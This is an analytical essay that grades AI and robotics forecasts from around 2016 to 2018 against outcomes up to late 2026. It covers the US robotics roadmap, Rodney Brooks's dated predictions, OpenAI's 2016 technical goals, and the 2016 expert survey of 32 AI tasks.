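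The record on robot hands is clearer. In 2016 Christensen thought the most advanced robots could grasp about as well as a one-year-old, according to UC San Diego. Ten years later Brooks found that hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly, and that machine learning had not sped up their improvement. Progress had come instead from suction grippers, which now pick objects out of a jumbled pile much better than any jointed hand. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot needs far less control over its grip. Suction grippers are useful in warehouses, but the roadmap had promised a human-like hand.

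Laboratory hands may well have met the ten-year goal, which asked only for "limited" dexterity and did not require a commercial product. The 2013 edition had also made the goal easier, perhaps by accident, by changing the 2009 edition's "tens of" joints to "ten or more". The fifteen-year goal of 2009, due in 2024, was not met. TechSpot reports that a federally funded team co-led by Kevin Lynch of Northwestern University aims to reach enough dexterity for basic humanlike tasks within ten years, which is less dexterity than the roadmap's goal for 2024. The 2024 edition, sponsored by the Computing Community Consortium (2024) among others, said that the United States was "no longer the leader in robotics".

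### How Brooks dated his predictions

Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for four decades when he published his list. He had taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, whose vacuum cleaners are the most successful household robots so far. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, promised to review his forecasts every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He used three codes:

- NET ("no earlier than") a year means that the thing will not happen before that year.
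- BY a year means that it will have happened by then.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which makes a window.

Brooks based his dates on how developed each technology already was. If companies had deployed something at scale and only needed to improve it, as with electric cars, he thought the improvement might come fairly soon. If it existed only as a prototype, wide use was still a long way off, and if nobody had shown it even in a laboratory, much further. He also added time for adoption, which he thought people always underestimate. His example was IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet that engineers defined in 1996. By his rules of thumb it should have been universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic.

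A "no earlier than" (NET) date is much easier to get right than it looks. Brooks counts one as accurate if the year arrives and the event has not happened, so "no earlier than 2028" is right if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. A forecaster who had written "no earlier than ten years from now" for every hard problem in robotics since 1960 would have an excellent record. A NET date can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, while a median date can be too early or too late.

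Brooks set a latest date for only one of his four main entries on robots' physical skills, which was hands by 2040, and he added "(I hope!)". He also predicted that academics would be grumbling about the limits of deep learning "BY 2017", which was an even safer entry because he published the list on the first day of 2018.

### Robots in homes and on doorsteps

The table shows how Brooks graded the main capabilities on his list in January and July 2026.

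| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's grading in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Still open; very slow progress on jointed hands |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet; the product dates are "in real danger" |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks | NET 2028 | Declared correct in July, 18 months early |
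| Carrying a package the last ten yards into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demonstration; 2028 date declared correct in July |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |

Brooks's standard for moving around a home is that a robot can cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps in a house it has never seen, as most four-year-olds can. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cross a cluttered room and manage even a single step. Amazon's Astro and the Matic vacuum cleaner navigate well, but only on flat floors. He does not count small four-legged robots, which can climb stairs, because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful after the climb. The 2018 entry asked only for a robot that can navigate, so this exclusion favours his prediction, though he says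 a four-legged robot would still slip and be unable to open most doors.

Care of the elderly is harder because the robot has to bear part of a person's weight. It must help somebody out of bed or onto a toilet, and respond when they suddenly lean on it. In January Brooks acknowledged that a few laboratories had shown robots doing one such task. By July he was asking for a demonstration that "works again and again", and said none existed for any of these tasks.

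On the last ten yards of delivery, Brooks recalls a 2019 film by a carmaker and a robot company in which a humanoid steps out of a van and leaves a package on a front stoop, with a wide sidewalk and three steps. He thinks robots are not much closer to doing this reliably now. Small food-delivery robots don't qualify because one person loads them, another unloads them and a third stands by to take control remotely.

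Most of this evidence comes from Brooks, who has something to gain from it. He co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he has argued for years that humanoid robots are the wrong design. But companies have raised billions of dollars to build household robots, and if his central claim were wrong, any of them could show it by putting a robot to work in a stranger's house. Some of their executives agree with him. He quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, as telling the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that such robots "are not yet well defined products". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that general-purpose AI in robots could not do basic housework.

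These gradings also show how little a NET date can record, because under Brooks's scoring rule a delay can only prove the date right. By July 2026 he thought that the robots for elderly people were "much, much further away" than 2028 and that he had been far too optimistic about research funding, yet he declared the prediction correct. He also considers the product dates for home robots "in real danger" because nobody has shown a demonstration, even though a delay would not count against them. He evidently thinks of the dates as rough estimates of when things will happen, and by that standard several were too early.

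Brooks still did much better than the optimists. In 2016 the roboticists promoting the roadmap expected a "major wave of companion robots" to enter the market shortly, and it had not arrived ten years later. Brooks also tracks 20 predictions executives made by 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the start of 2026, and by his count none of those had come true.

### Taxis with remote help

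Brooks may have been too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one city, before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because Waymo's cars can call on people in a control center for advice, which in his view means they are not driverless. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but whose underlying technology isn't what companies had promised.

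A reader could fairly object that this lets Brooks judge his own forecasts. Passengers do travel in cars with no one in the driver's seat, and the 2018 entry does not mention remote advice. A forecaster who can add conditions after the event can defend almost any prediction.

Brooks answers that "driverless" had a settled meaning in 2018, which was what engineers call level 4. A level 4 car never needs a human to take over, as long as it stays within a certain area and certain weather. The hopes for cheap taxis also depended on having nobody to pay. Waymo's remote staff do not steer, but they can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks had warned in the original post that people would claim his predictions had already happened, and that he would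 have to argue back.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports Brooks. Waymo's cars should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. With thousands of lights out, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. In an explanation Brooks quotes, Waymo said that more than 7,000 crossings went well and that the backlog added to congestion. The cars evidently needed human help. The companies don't publish how often people help, but Brooks repeats a common belief that it is every few miles.

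But he has not applied one standard throughout. Another entry says that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 Brooks agreed to count cars with remote help for this entry and declared himself right anyway, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. That is a reasonable way to argue, because a prediction that survives the looser test survives the strict one too. The looser test would cause trouble for his 2032 entry, however, and there he has kept the strict one. It would also count against his entry for the first restricted taxi service in a major city, if the Phoenix area, where Waymo started in 2020, qualifies. (He dated that one NET 2022 in the original post and NET 2021 in the 2026 tables, probably through a copying error. Waymo was earlier than both.)

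Brooks's best defense of the 2032 entry, which he mentions only in passing, is that it requires "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points. On his two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, Waymo chose where to pick him up, and the car rarely stopped right at his house. The original entry included this condition but not the rule about remote help. Going by the wording alone, Waymo probably just missed meeting the entry in 2025, and a few more convenient stopping places would have made Brooks's date wrong by several years.

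### A hit he marked as a miss

Brooks's strictness does not always work in his favor. In 2018 he predicted that a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable patterns would appear in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in deployed systems in 2025. This was the entry closest to what AI became. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met half of the description, because it did not repeat itself in obvious ways but remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he concluded that he had been too optimistic, because a real solution would need some kind of memory for past events and probably a model that keeps updating itself.

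The original entry did not require that much. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for facts about its users in 2024, and in 2025 let it draw on their past conversations. The software stores this material outside the model and adds the relevant parts to the model's input. This memory is crude, and Brooks is right that it falls short of an agent that understands how a person's life is going. But it does carry context from one month to the next, and hundreds of millions of people had access to it in the year he named, so a neutral judge might well have counted his prediction as correct.

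### The next big thing

Brooks did claim credit for language models under a different entry. He had predicted that a "generally agreed upon 'next big thing'" beyond deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He said that people were already working on it and had published papers about it. In January 2024 he decided that language models were that next big thing. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the network design these models use, had appeared in June 2017.

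Brooks deserves some credit for the date. If big things in AI arrive at random, about once a decade, the chance that the next one comes between five and ten years from now is e^−0.5 − e^−1, or about 24%, so his prediction was risky. He also had some luck, as he says himself. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before his predicted period began, but he counts it from 2023 because that is when everyone agreed it was important.

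The part about published papers deserves much less credit, because almost anything that became big by 2027 would have had some precursor in work published by 2017. AI ideas are usually published years before they become famous. Brooks traces one of the main ingredients of deep learning to a 1979 paper, more than 30 years before deep learning took over computer vision.

The word "beyond" in the entry is also a problem, because language models are deep learning. In January 2026 Brooks himself described them as resting on the same kind of network with many more layers. When a commenter on the original post objected that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only the excitement, which would move on to a new "poster child". Language models fit the entry if it is about excitement, but as a technical forecast it was wrong, because the next big thing was deep learning at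 a much larger scale.

The entry scores almost nothing on coverage. Brooks admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models). At the start of January 2023, a month after the launch of ChatGPT, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) records him saying that month that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo" as a sign that everything had changed. He could expect the public to get excited and also think it would be wrong without contradicting himself. But someone using his list in 2018 to prepare for the next big thing would not have known whether to study language, robots or logic.

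### What neither list covered

The roadmap and Brooks disagreed about how soon robots would arrive, and Brooks was usually closer. They agreed much more about which capabilities were worth predicting dates for. The 2013 roadmap has chapters on manufacturing, health care, service robots, space and defense. Its manufacturing chapter treats language mainly as a way to control a machine. The owner of a small workshop reprograms a robot with "voice commands and gestures", for example. The chapter also mentions natural-language programming as something that might help robots and people work together. The roadmap calls for provably bug-free factory designs but sets no goal for a machine that could write a program, which is an understandable omission in a document about robotics.

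Brooks has less excuse for leaving out writing, translation, programming and mathematics, because he headed his table "AI and ML" (machine learning). Six of its 14 entries are about robots and their abilities, and another six predict what academics, journalists and investors will think. The other two are the conversational agent and an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse". As late as January 2026, Brooks described coding assistants as a field of "high impact, but narrow use".

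Brooks's most mistaken forecast about AI appeared just below the table. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people can do, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". Within five years, a single chatbot could draft a letter, explain a tax form and debug a program, though it still couldn't do physical tasks such as carrying a package up three steps. Brooks gave this forecast no date and did not grade it in his 2026 scorecards.

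## OpenAI's technical goals of June 2016

OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, was a six-month-old non-profit laboratory when it published its list of technical goals on 20 June 2016. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all helped to found OpenAI, wrote the list. Brooks expected AI to remain a collection of single-purpose tools, but OpenAI was looking for general learning methods and chose projects it hoped would lead to them. The list has four goals and, like the Knoxville roadmap, no dates.

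### The four goals

The first goal was to measure progress. OpenAI (2016) found intelligence tricky to define but needed a metric to focus its research, so it chose "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across many environments. An environment is a simulated world, such as a game, in which the agent observes what is happening, acts and receives a score. OpenAI wanted every environment to use the same format so that a single agent could attempt games, robotics and language tasks.

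The second goal was a robot that could do basic housework. OpenAI would buy the robot and supply the software. Researchers already had techniques for particular chores, and OpenAI believed that learning algorithms could become reliable enough for a general-purpose machine. It also considered robotics a good testbed for other problems in AI.

The third goal was "an agent with useful natural language understanding". It would carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous. OpenAI saw promising algorithms for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, all of which learned from examples with correct answers, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for these harder tasks.

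The fourth goal was a single agent that could solve any game in the metric. Games are varied miniature worlds, and OpenAI thought that learning them quickly would take significant advances in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and in generative models, which learn to produce data such as images or text.

OpenAI did not rank the goals. It expected progress on any of them to help the others and warned that the details might change. Fortune (2016) opened its report that day with the robot and mentioned language later.

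### Universe and OpenAI Five

OpenAI had already released Gym, a toolkit for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, in April 2016. In December it extended the idea with *Universe*, a platform on which an agent used a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments. Most were simple browser games, but it also included 80 small office-like tasks, ranging from clicking a button to replying to an email. OpenAI hoped that agents would later look things up on the internet and manage people's calendars.

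Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which researchers could then apply to robotics and language. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Import AI* that AI's new battleground was environments and computation "rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). He was right about computation, but the breakthrough in language came from a very large static dataset of text.

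A basic problem with Universe was that some tasks gave agents almost no reward to learn from. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random will soon score a point in Pong, and OpenAI's starter agent mastered a fast version of that game in an hour. But the same agent will almost never book a flight by accident, so it gets no reward. By the time of the release, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning failed on some browser tasks, which agents managed only by imitating recordings of people.

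Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, called the field's focus on games "a misstep" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that his own project had come "way too early". Karpathy says he was suspicious of games even then. He said this in hindsight, but the way developers build computer-using agents today supports him. They train the agents on top of a language model, which has already learned from text what a booking form is for. Universe's tasks gave a good picture of what agents would eventually do for people, but OpenAI was trying to build those agents before it had the language models they depended on.

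OpenAI's best-known result on the games goal was OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. This did not meet the fourth goal, which called for one agent that could play many games. OpenAI Five played only Dota 2, and with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI had tried to train it with up to 25, but could not bring the newer ones up to professional level in time (OpenAI, 2019). After the match, OpenAI retired the system from competition.

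The project did teach OpenAI that it could succeed by scaling up existing methods. The researchers had chosen Dota because it seemed beyond existing algorithms, and they expected to need sophisticated new ones, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which plans at several levels of detail. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the techniques they ended up using as existing ones. Over ten months, the system practised against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years. The version that beat OG had used eight times as much computing as the one that lost to professionals in 2018, and it won 99.9% of its games against that earlier version. In a later account of its history, OpenAI wrote that its 2017 Dota work had also shown it would need far more computing than it had imagined.

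### The robot hand

OpenAI's robotics team started with a Rubik's cube rather than housework. In May 2017 it set out to make a human-like hand solve the cube, because it believed such a hand would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. The team bought a type of hand that had existed for about 15 years and trained the software in simulation, using the same reinforcement-learning code as OpenAI Five. The simulated hand solved the cube within two months, but a year later the physical hand could still only turn a block around.

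No simulation gets friction and elasticity exactly right, so a network that relies on the simulated values fails on a real hand. The team therefore started with one simulated world and, whenever the network did well enough, automatically widened the range of conditions, including the cube's size and weight and the friction of the fingers. A network that can cope with thousands of slightly different worlds has a good chance of coping with the real one. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the hand kept working, though less well, while somebody prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

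OpenAI's robot hand solved the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time from moderate scrambles and 20% of the time from the hardest ones. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to turn them without dropping the cube. This was impressive dexterity for 2019, but a household robot that failed this often would not be much use.

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the decision on a podcast the following July. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as saying that the team had thought it "could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". But OpenAI was making its fastest progress where data was plentiful, and robotics had too little. According to VentureBeat, he also said that pre-training gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed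 in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. His explanation is plausible, as is VentureBeat's suspicion that money mattered too, since robots are expensive to develop and OpenAI had begun to sell access to its language models.

OpenAI has since returned to robotics, but ten years after the list it still has not met the second goal. It first invested in or worked with other companies, including the humanoid-robot makers 1X and Figure (eWeek, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*), and in February 2025 it opened its own laboratory. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) describes about 100 people collecting data there to teach a robotic arm household tasks, though insiders called the effort exploratory. The data collection suggests that OpenAI took Zaremba's diagnosis seriously.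 Altman has since said that OpenAI's robots will first help specialists build infrastructure, and that everyone might eventually have a personal one (The Decoder, *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*).

### From product reviews to GPT

OpenAI's first step toward the language goal was a network trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. In work published in April 2017, its researchers found that the network had also learned to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, and that a single one of its 4,096 units carried almost all of that information. With a simple classifier added, the network set a record of 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews. It needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier system that had used 6,920.

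The researchers had not designed the network to detect sentiment, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) says they were "very surprised" that it did. They had enlarged an existing type of model. They suggested that large networks trained to predict the next step in their input might generally learn useful features. Two of them, Sutskever and Brockman, had signed the 2016 list. A third, Alec Radford, had helped to connect environments to Universe.

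Radford went on to lead the work on the first GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018. It learned in two stages. In the first, it read more than 7,000 unpublished books and learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusted the network's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

*L*₁ = Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *u*ᵢ is the token that actually came next, and *k* is the number of earlier tokens the network takes as input. The sum rises when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains each next token.

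In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researchers trained the same network on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. They added a single output layer and maximized *L*₂ + ½*L*₁, where *L*₂ is the corresponding sum for the correct labels. Keeping the original objective, *L*₁, at half weight helped the network generalize.

OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) presents this method as a combination of two existing ideas, pre-training and the transformer. In 2015, a year before OpenAI drew up its list, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le proposed pre-training a network on language modelling and then fine-tuning it, and achieved record results in classifying text, as *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) acknowledges. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers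 introduced in 2017, was better than Dai and Le's type of network at connecting words that are far apart.

The number of tasks one model could handle was new. Earlier researchers had often built a separate network for each task on top of the pre-trained one. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* changed the format of the tasks instead. For a reading test, it combined the passage and question with each possible answer to make separate strings, which the model then scored. With almost no changes to the network, the model set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, the best score rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.

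The model also had limited abilities without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" at the end and checked which word the model rated as more likely to come next, "positive" or "negative". This was right about 80% of the time. OpenAI noted that such abilities improved steadily as the model got better at predicting text, and that it had trained the model for a month on only one eight-chip machine. By OpenAI's own figures, OpenAI Five, the video-game system the laboratory worked on in 2018 and 2019, used more than 800 times as much computing.

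GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were much larger versions of the same basic design. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI closed its robotics team a few months after GPT-3 came out.

The table sorts the ingredients of a ChatGPT-style assistant by whether OpenAI could have used them when it wrote the list.

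| Ingredient | Available in June 2016? |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the next word as a training objective | Yes |
| Pre-training on text, then fine-tuning | Yes, since 2015 |
| The transformer | No, 2017 |
| One text format for many tasks | In part; the first GPT extended earlier work |
| Training on people's preferences between answers | Not for language models |
| Very large scale | Possible in principle, but nobody had paid for it |

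The first GPT mostly did not need the new learning algorithms that OpenAI had expected, since it used an old training procedure with a new network design, the transformer. The expectation fits the later steps better, because the training on human preferences that helped OpenAI get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT counts as a new way for a language model to learn. The expectation of new "paradigms" is harder to score. Replacing a separate model for each task with one pre-trained model certainly changed how the field worked, but the word is so broad that it would have fitted almost any success.

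### How much the list foresaw

OpenAI's list covered the capabilities that mattered well. Its third goal describes today's AI assistants better than anything in the Knoxville scenarios or in Brooks's table. People mostly use ChatGPT for conversation, reading documents and following complex instructions, and agents now carry out long tasks from a written description.

The list would have been much less useful as a guide to where AI was going. A reader in 2016 who gave its goals equal weight would have given language a quarter of their attention, and one who followed the press coverage would have given it less. Generative models, the family that includes GPT, appear in the list only as something that would help with games. Sutskever also hoped to get to language by way of Universe, which reversed the order in which progress came.

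The list is also subject to a selection effect. People still read it because OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT, and a laboratory that succeeds with language is likely to have had language among its goals. The list is therefore weak evidence of how well AI laboratories in 2016 generally foresaw later developments.

Five weeks after the goals, OpenAI published a second list, of problems it wanted to recruit people to work on. In *Special projects*, Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) proposed an agent that could win programming competitions, because a program that writes programs would be "very powerful". They also wanted AI defenses against hackers, and predicted that "an early use of AI will be to break into computer systems". Programming and computer security are two of the largest gaps in the lists from Knoxville and the roboticists, but OpenAI had listed both by July 2016. Its list also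 included a project to detect secret AI breakthroughs from clues such as movements in financial markets, and another to build a huge simulation whose inhabitants would discover language for themselves.

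## The 2016 expert survey of 32 tasks

From 3 May to 28 June 2016, while OpenAI was drawing up its goals, Grace and colleagues surveyed hundreds of researchers about what AI would be able to do and when. Unlike OpenAI's list, which was undated, the survey had several dates for every task. The ten-year forecast period ended in the summer of 2026.

### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Those who replied were similar in seniority and home region to a sample of those who didn't, but had fewer citations. About four in five worked in academia. They presumably knew a lot about training networks, but most had no special knowledge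 of robot hands, pop music or research mathematics.

According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each person received four of the 32 tasks at random, so only a few dozen people considered any one task. The researchers asked half of them, the "years group", how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half, the "probabilities group", how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Thirty-one people considered the task about proving theorems, so each group's median for it comes from about 15 answers.

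Eight of the 32 tasks are about games, including one in which a machine must explain its moves. Nine are about using language, and five about speech or images. Three are physical: folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a race. The list also has two tasks each in mathematics, programming and music, and one in which a system works out the physical laws of a virtual world.

Some of the tasks came from the research of the time. One was to build a network that learns to sort lists much longer than those it saw in training, which several recent systems had failed to do or had done only with heavy hints. Other tasks, such as answering questions and writing essays, were things that ordinary people later used AI for.

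### Two gradings in 2023

Levermore (2023) graded the list six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if it could be done within a year, so he treated the tasks that somebody had publicly done by February 2023 as those that had been feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He used only the years group, because the probabilities group's earliest date was 2026.

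To find how many tasks the experts had expected by then, he sorted them by the probability their median dates implied, estimated a typical figure for each set, and added them up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

That is close to his own count of 10, which he was 90% confident lay between 7 and 15.

The experts' Brier score is 0.21 in the version of Levermore's post on AI Impacts' main website and 0.19 in the version on its blog. In both versions, he also scores altered forecasts to show whether the experts could easily have done better.

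| Forecasts | Main website | Blog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Every date 1.2 times nearer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(The summaries at the top of the posts differ from some of these figures by 0.01.)

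The higher score is probably the right one. Levermore gave each task the highest probability whose forecast date had passed, or 10% if none had. That makes 24 forecasts of 10%, of which six came true; seven of 50%, of which three came true; and one of 90%, for poker, which came true. These forecasts score 0.21, about the same as someone who knew only how many tasks would be achieved. Levermore acknowledges that the rounding is a little unfair to the experts, because a task given a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten should have more than a 10% chance after five and a half.

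Levermore shuffled the dates only once, and that shuffle makes the experts' advantage look larger than it is. Across all possible shuffles, the same forecasts would score about 0.27 on average. The experts did better than that, so they knew something about which tasks would come first.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, accepted the same ten tasks in 2023 and added an eleventh, the high-school essay. Adding the essay would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Alexander compared each task with its median year and found six dates too early and six too late, which suggests no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

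The tasks AI achieved well before their median predicted years were transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of harder question, reconstructing a scene from video and explaining a machine's moves in a game. All but the video task involve producing language or code. The overdue tasks were mostly games, along with laundry and phone banking. The experts had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in several other areas, and in early 2023 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

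### Why the published years differ

Alexander's years differ from those in the paper by Grace and colleagues that reported the survey. He gives 2023 for AI writing good history essays, while the paper gives 2026. For publishable theorems, he gives 2066, while the paper's figure works out to 2059.

Both are correct summaries of the same survey. Alexander and Levermore took the median answer of the years group, while Grace and colleagues averaged the curves they had fitted to the answers from both groups. For essays, this made the date about three years later, because the probabilities group was much more doubtful, with a median answer of only a 25% chance by 2026.

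For theorems, averaging had the opposite effect and produced a date earlier than either group's middle answer. When most respondents put the chance of something near zero, they can't lower the average much, but a few who expect it within ten years can raise it a lot.

The choice of summary affects how impressive the survey looks. Alexander wrote that the experts had said AI would "probably be writing high school history essays in 2023", which is what happened. But 2023 is the median of about 20 answers, and a similar number of equally qualified people thought AI was unlikely to write such essays even by 2026.

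Round numbers add to the doubt. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the years group's median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of succeeding was exactly ten years. These tasks included writing Python code, assembling Lego and producing a song in the style of Taylor Swift. People probably answered "ten years" when a task seemed hard but not absurd. If so, the matching dates are weak evidence of how respondents compared these tasks.

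### The non-game tasks in late 2026

The table covers the 24 tasks that are not about games. The median years come from the years group. The third column shows Levermore and Alexander's 2023 verdicts, which differed only on essays. In the last column, "probably met" and "unclear" mark judgement calls.

| Task | Median year | Met by early 2023? | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort new images into unfamiliar classes | 2020–21 | Yes | Met |
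| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | Yes | Met |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2021 | Yes | Met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | No | Not met |
| Provide phone banking as well as a person | 2022 | No | Unclear |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2023 | No | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | Disputed | Met |
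| Recognize an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 | No | Probably met |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | Yes | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Yes | Met |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | Yes | Met |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | Yes | Met |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2026 | Yes | Met |
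| Read aloud so well that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 | No | Probably met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | No | Probably met |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films alone | 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Compose a US top-forty song | 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a Taylor Swift song | 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | No | Met |
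| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | No | Not met |
| Translate an unknown language from one parallel text | 2036 | No | Unclear |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | No | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | No | Met in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | No | Met in 2026, on a fair reading |

Essays are now an easy case. The task also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages. A language model's essay normally passes because the model composes new sentences. It might fail the software that schools have since bought to try to detect AI writing, but the survey's task didn't include that test.

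The grade for translation should have changed to "yes" soon after the 2023 gradings. The task requires AI to match a bilingual person with no training as a translator on most kinds of text in popular languages. Language models reached that standard with GPT-4 or shortly afterwards, close to the median year. Some judges would date it to 2022 and others to 2024, but hardly anyone would now say that AI falls short. The Python task is an even clearer "yes". AI could write quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, by 2021, and models now write programs far more advanced than the task requires.

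It is less clear whether AI can do the reading-aloud task. Ordinary listeners often can't tell a good synthetic voice from a recording, but the survey specified an expert listener, who might still notice something wrong over the length of a chapter. Phone banking is harder to settle because the system must annoy customers no more than human operators do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the cuts within weeks and said it had misjudged how many people it needed.

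Whether a song or novel becomes a hit depends on marketing and luck as well as quality. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song, "Walk My Walk", topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart because so few people still buy downloads, so the song doesn't show that AI can reach the main top forty. A bestselling novel would be harder still, since the model would have to keep a story interesting for hundreds of pages and readers would have to buy it. The survey's milestones require only that a lab could do these things if it tried, and a lab that succeeded might have good reasons not to advertise it.

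The 5 km race is the surprise among the physical tasks. When Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, slower than many joggers. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. Nobody has raced the robot against elite runners over 5 km, but the task was clearly feasible by the experts' median year.

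Folding laundry and assembling Lego sets both require handling physical objects. By the end of 2025 several companies had shown robots folding shirts and towels, but much more slowly than a shop employee would. Robots had also built small structures from a few Lego bricks. But an ordinary boxed set has hundreds of pieces, many of them tiny, and the robot must pick each one out of a heap and press it into place without breaking what it has already built.

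AI had reached 16 of the 24 tasks by late 2026, counting "probably met" as met and "unclear" as not met. The ten-year forecasts from the group that gave probabilities add up to about 9 of these tasks. The group that gave years came closer, with about 13 if we interpolate between its dates.

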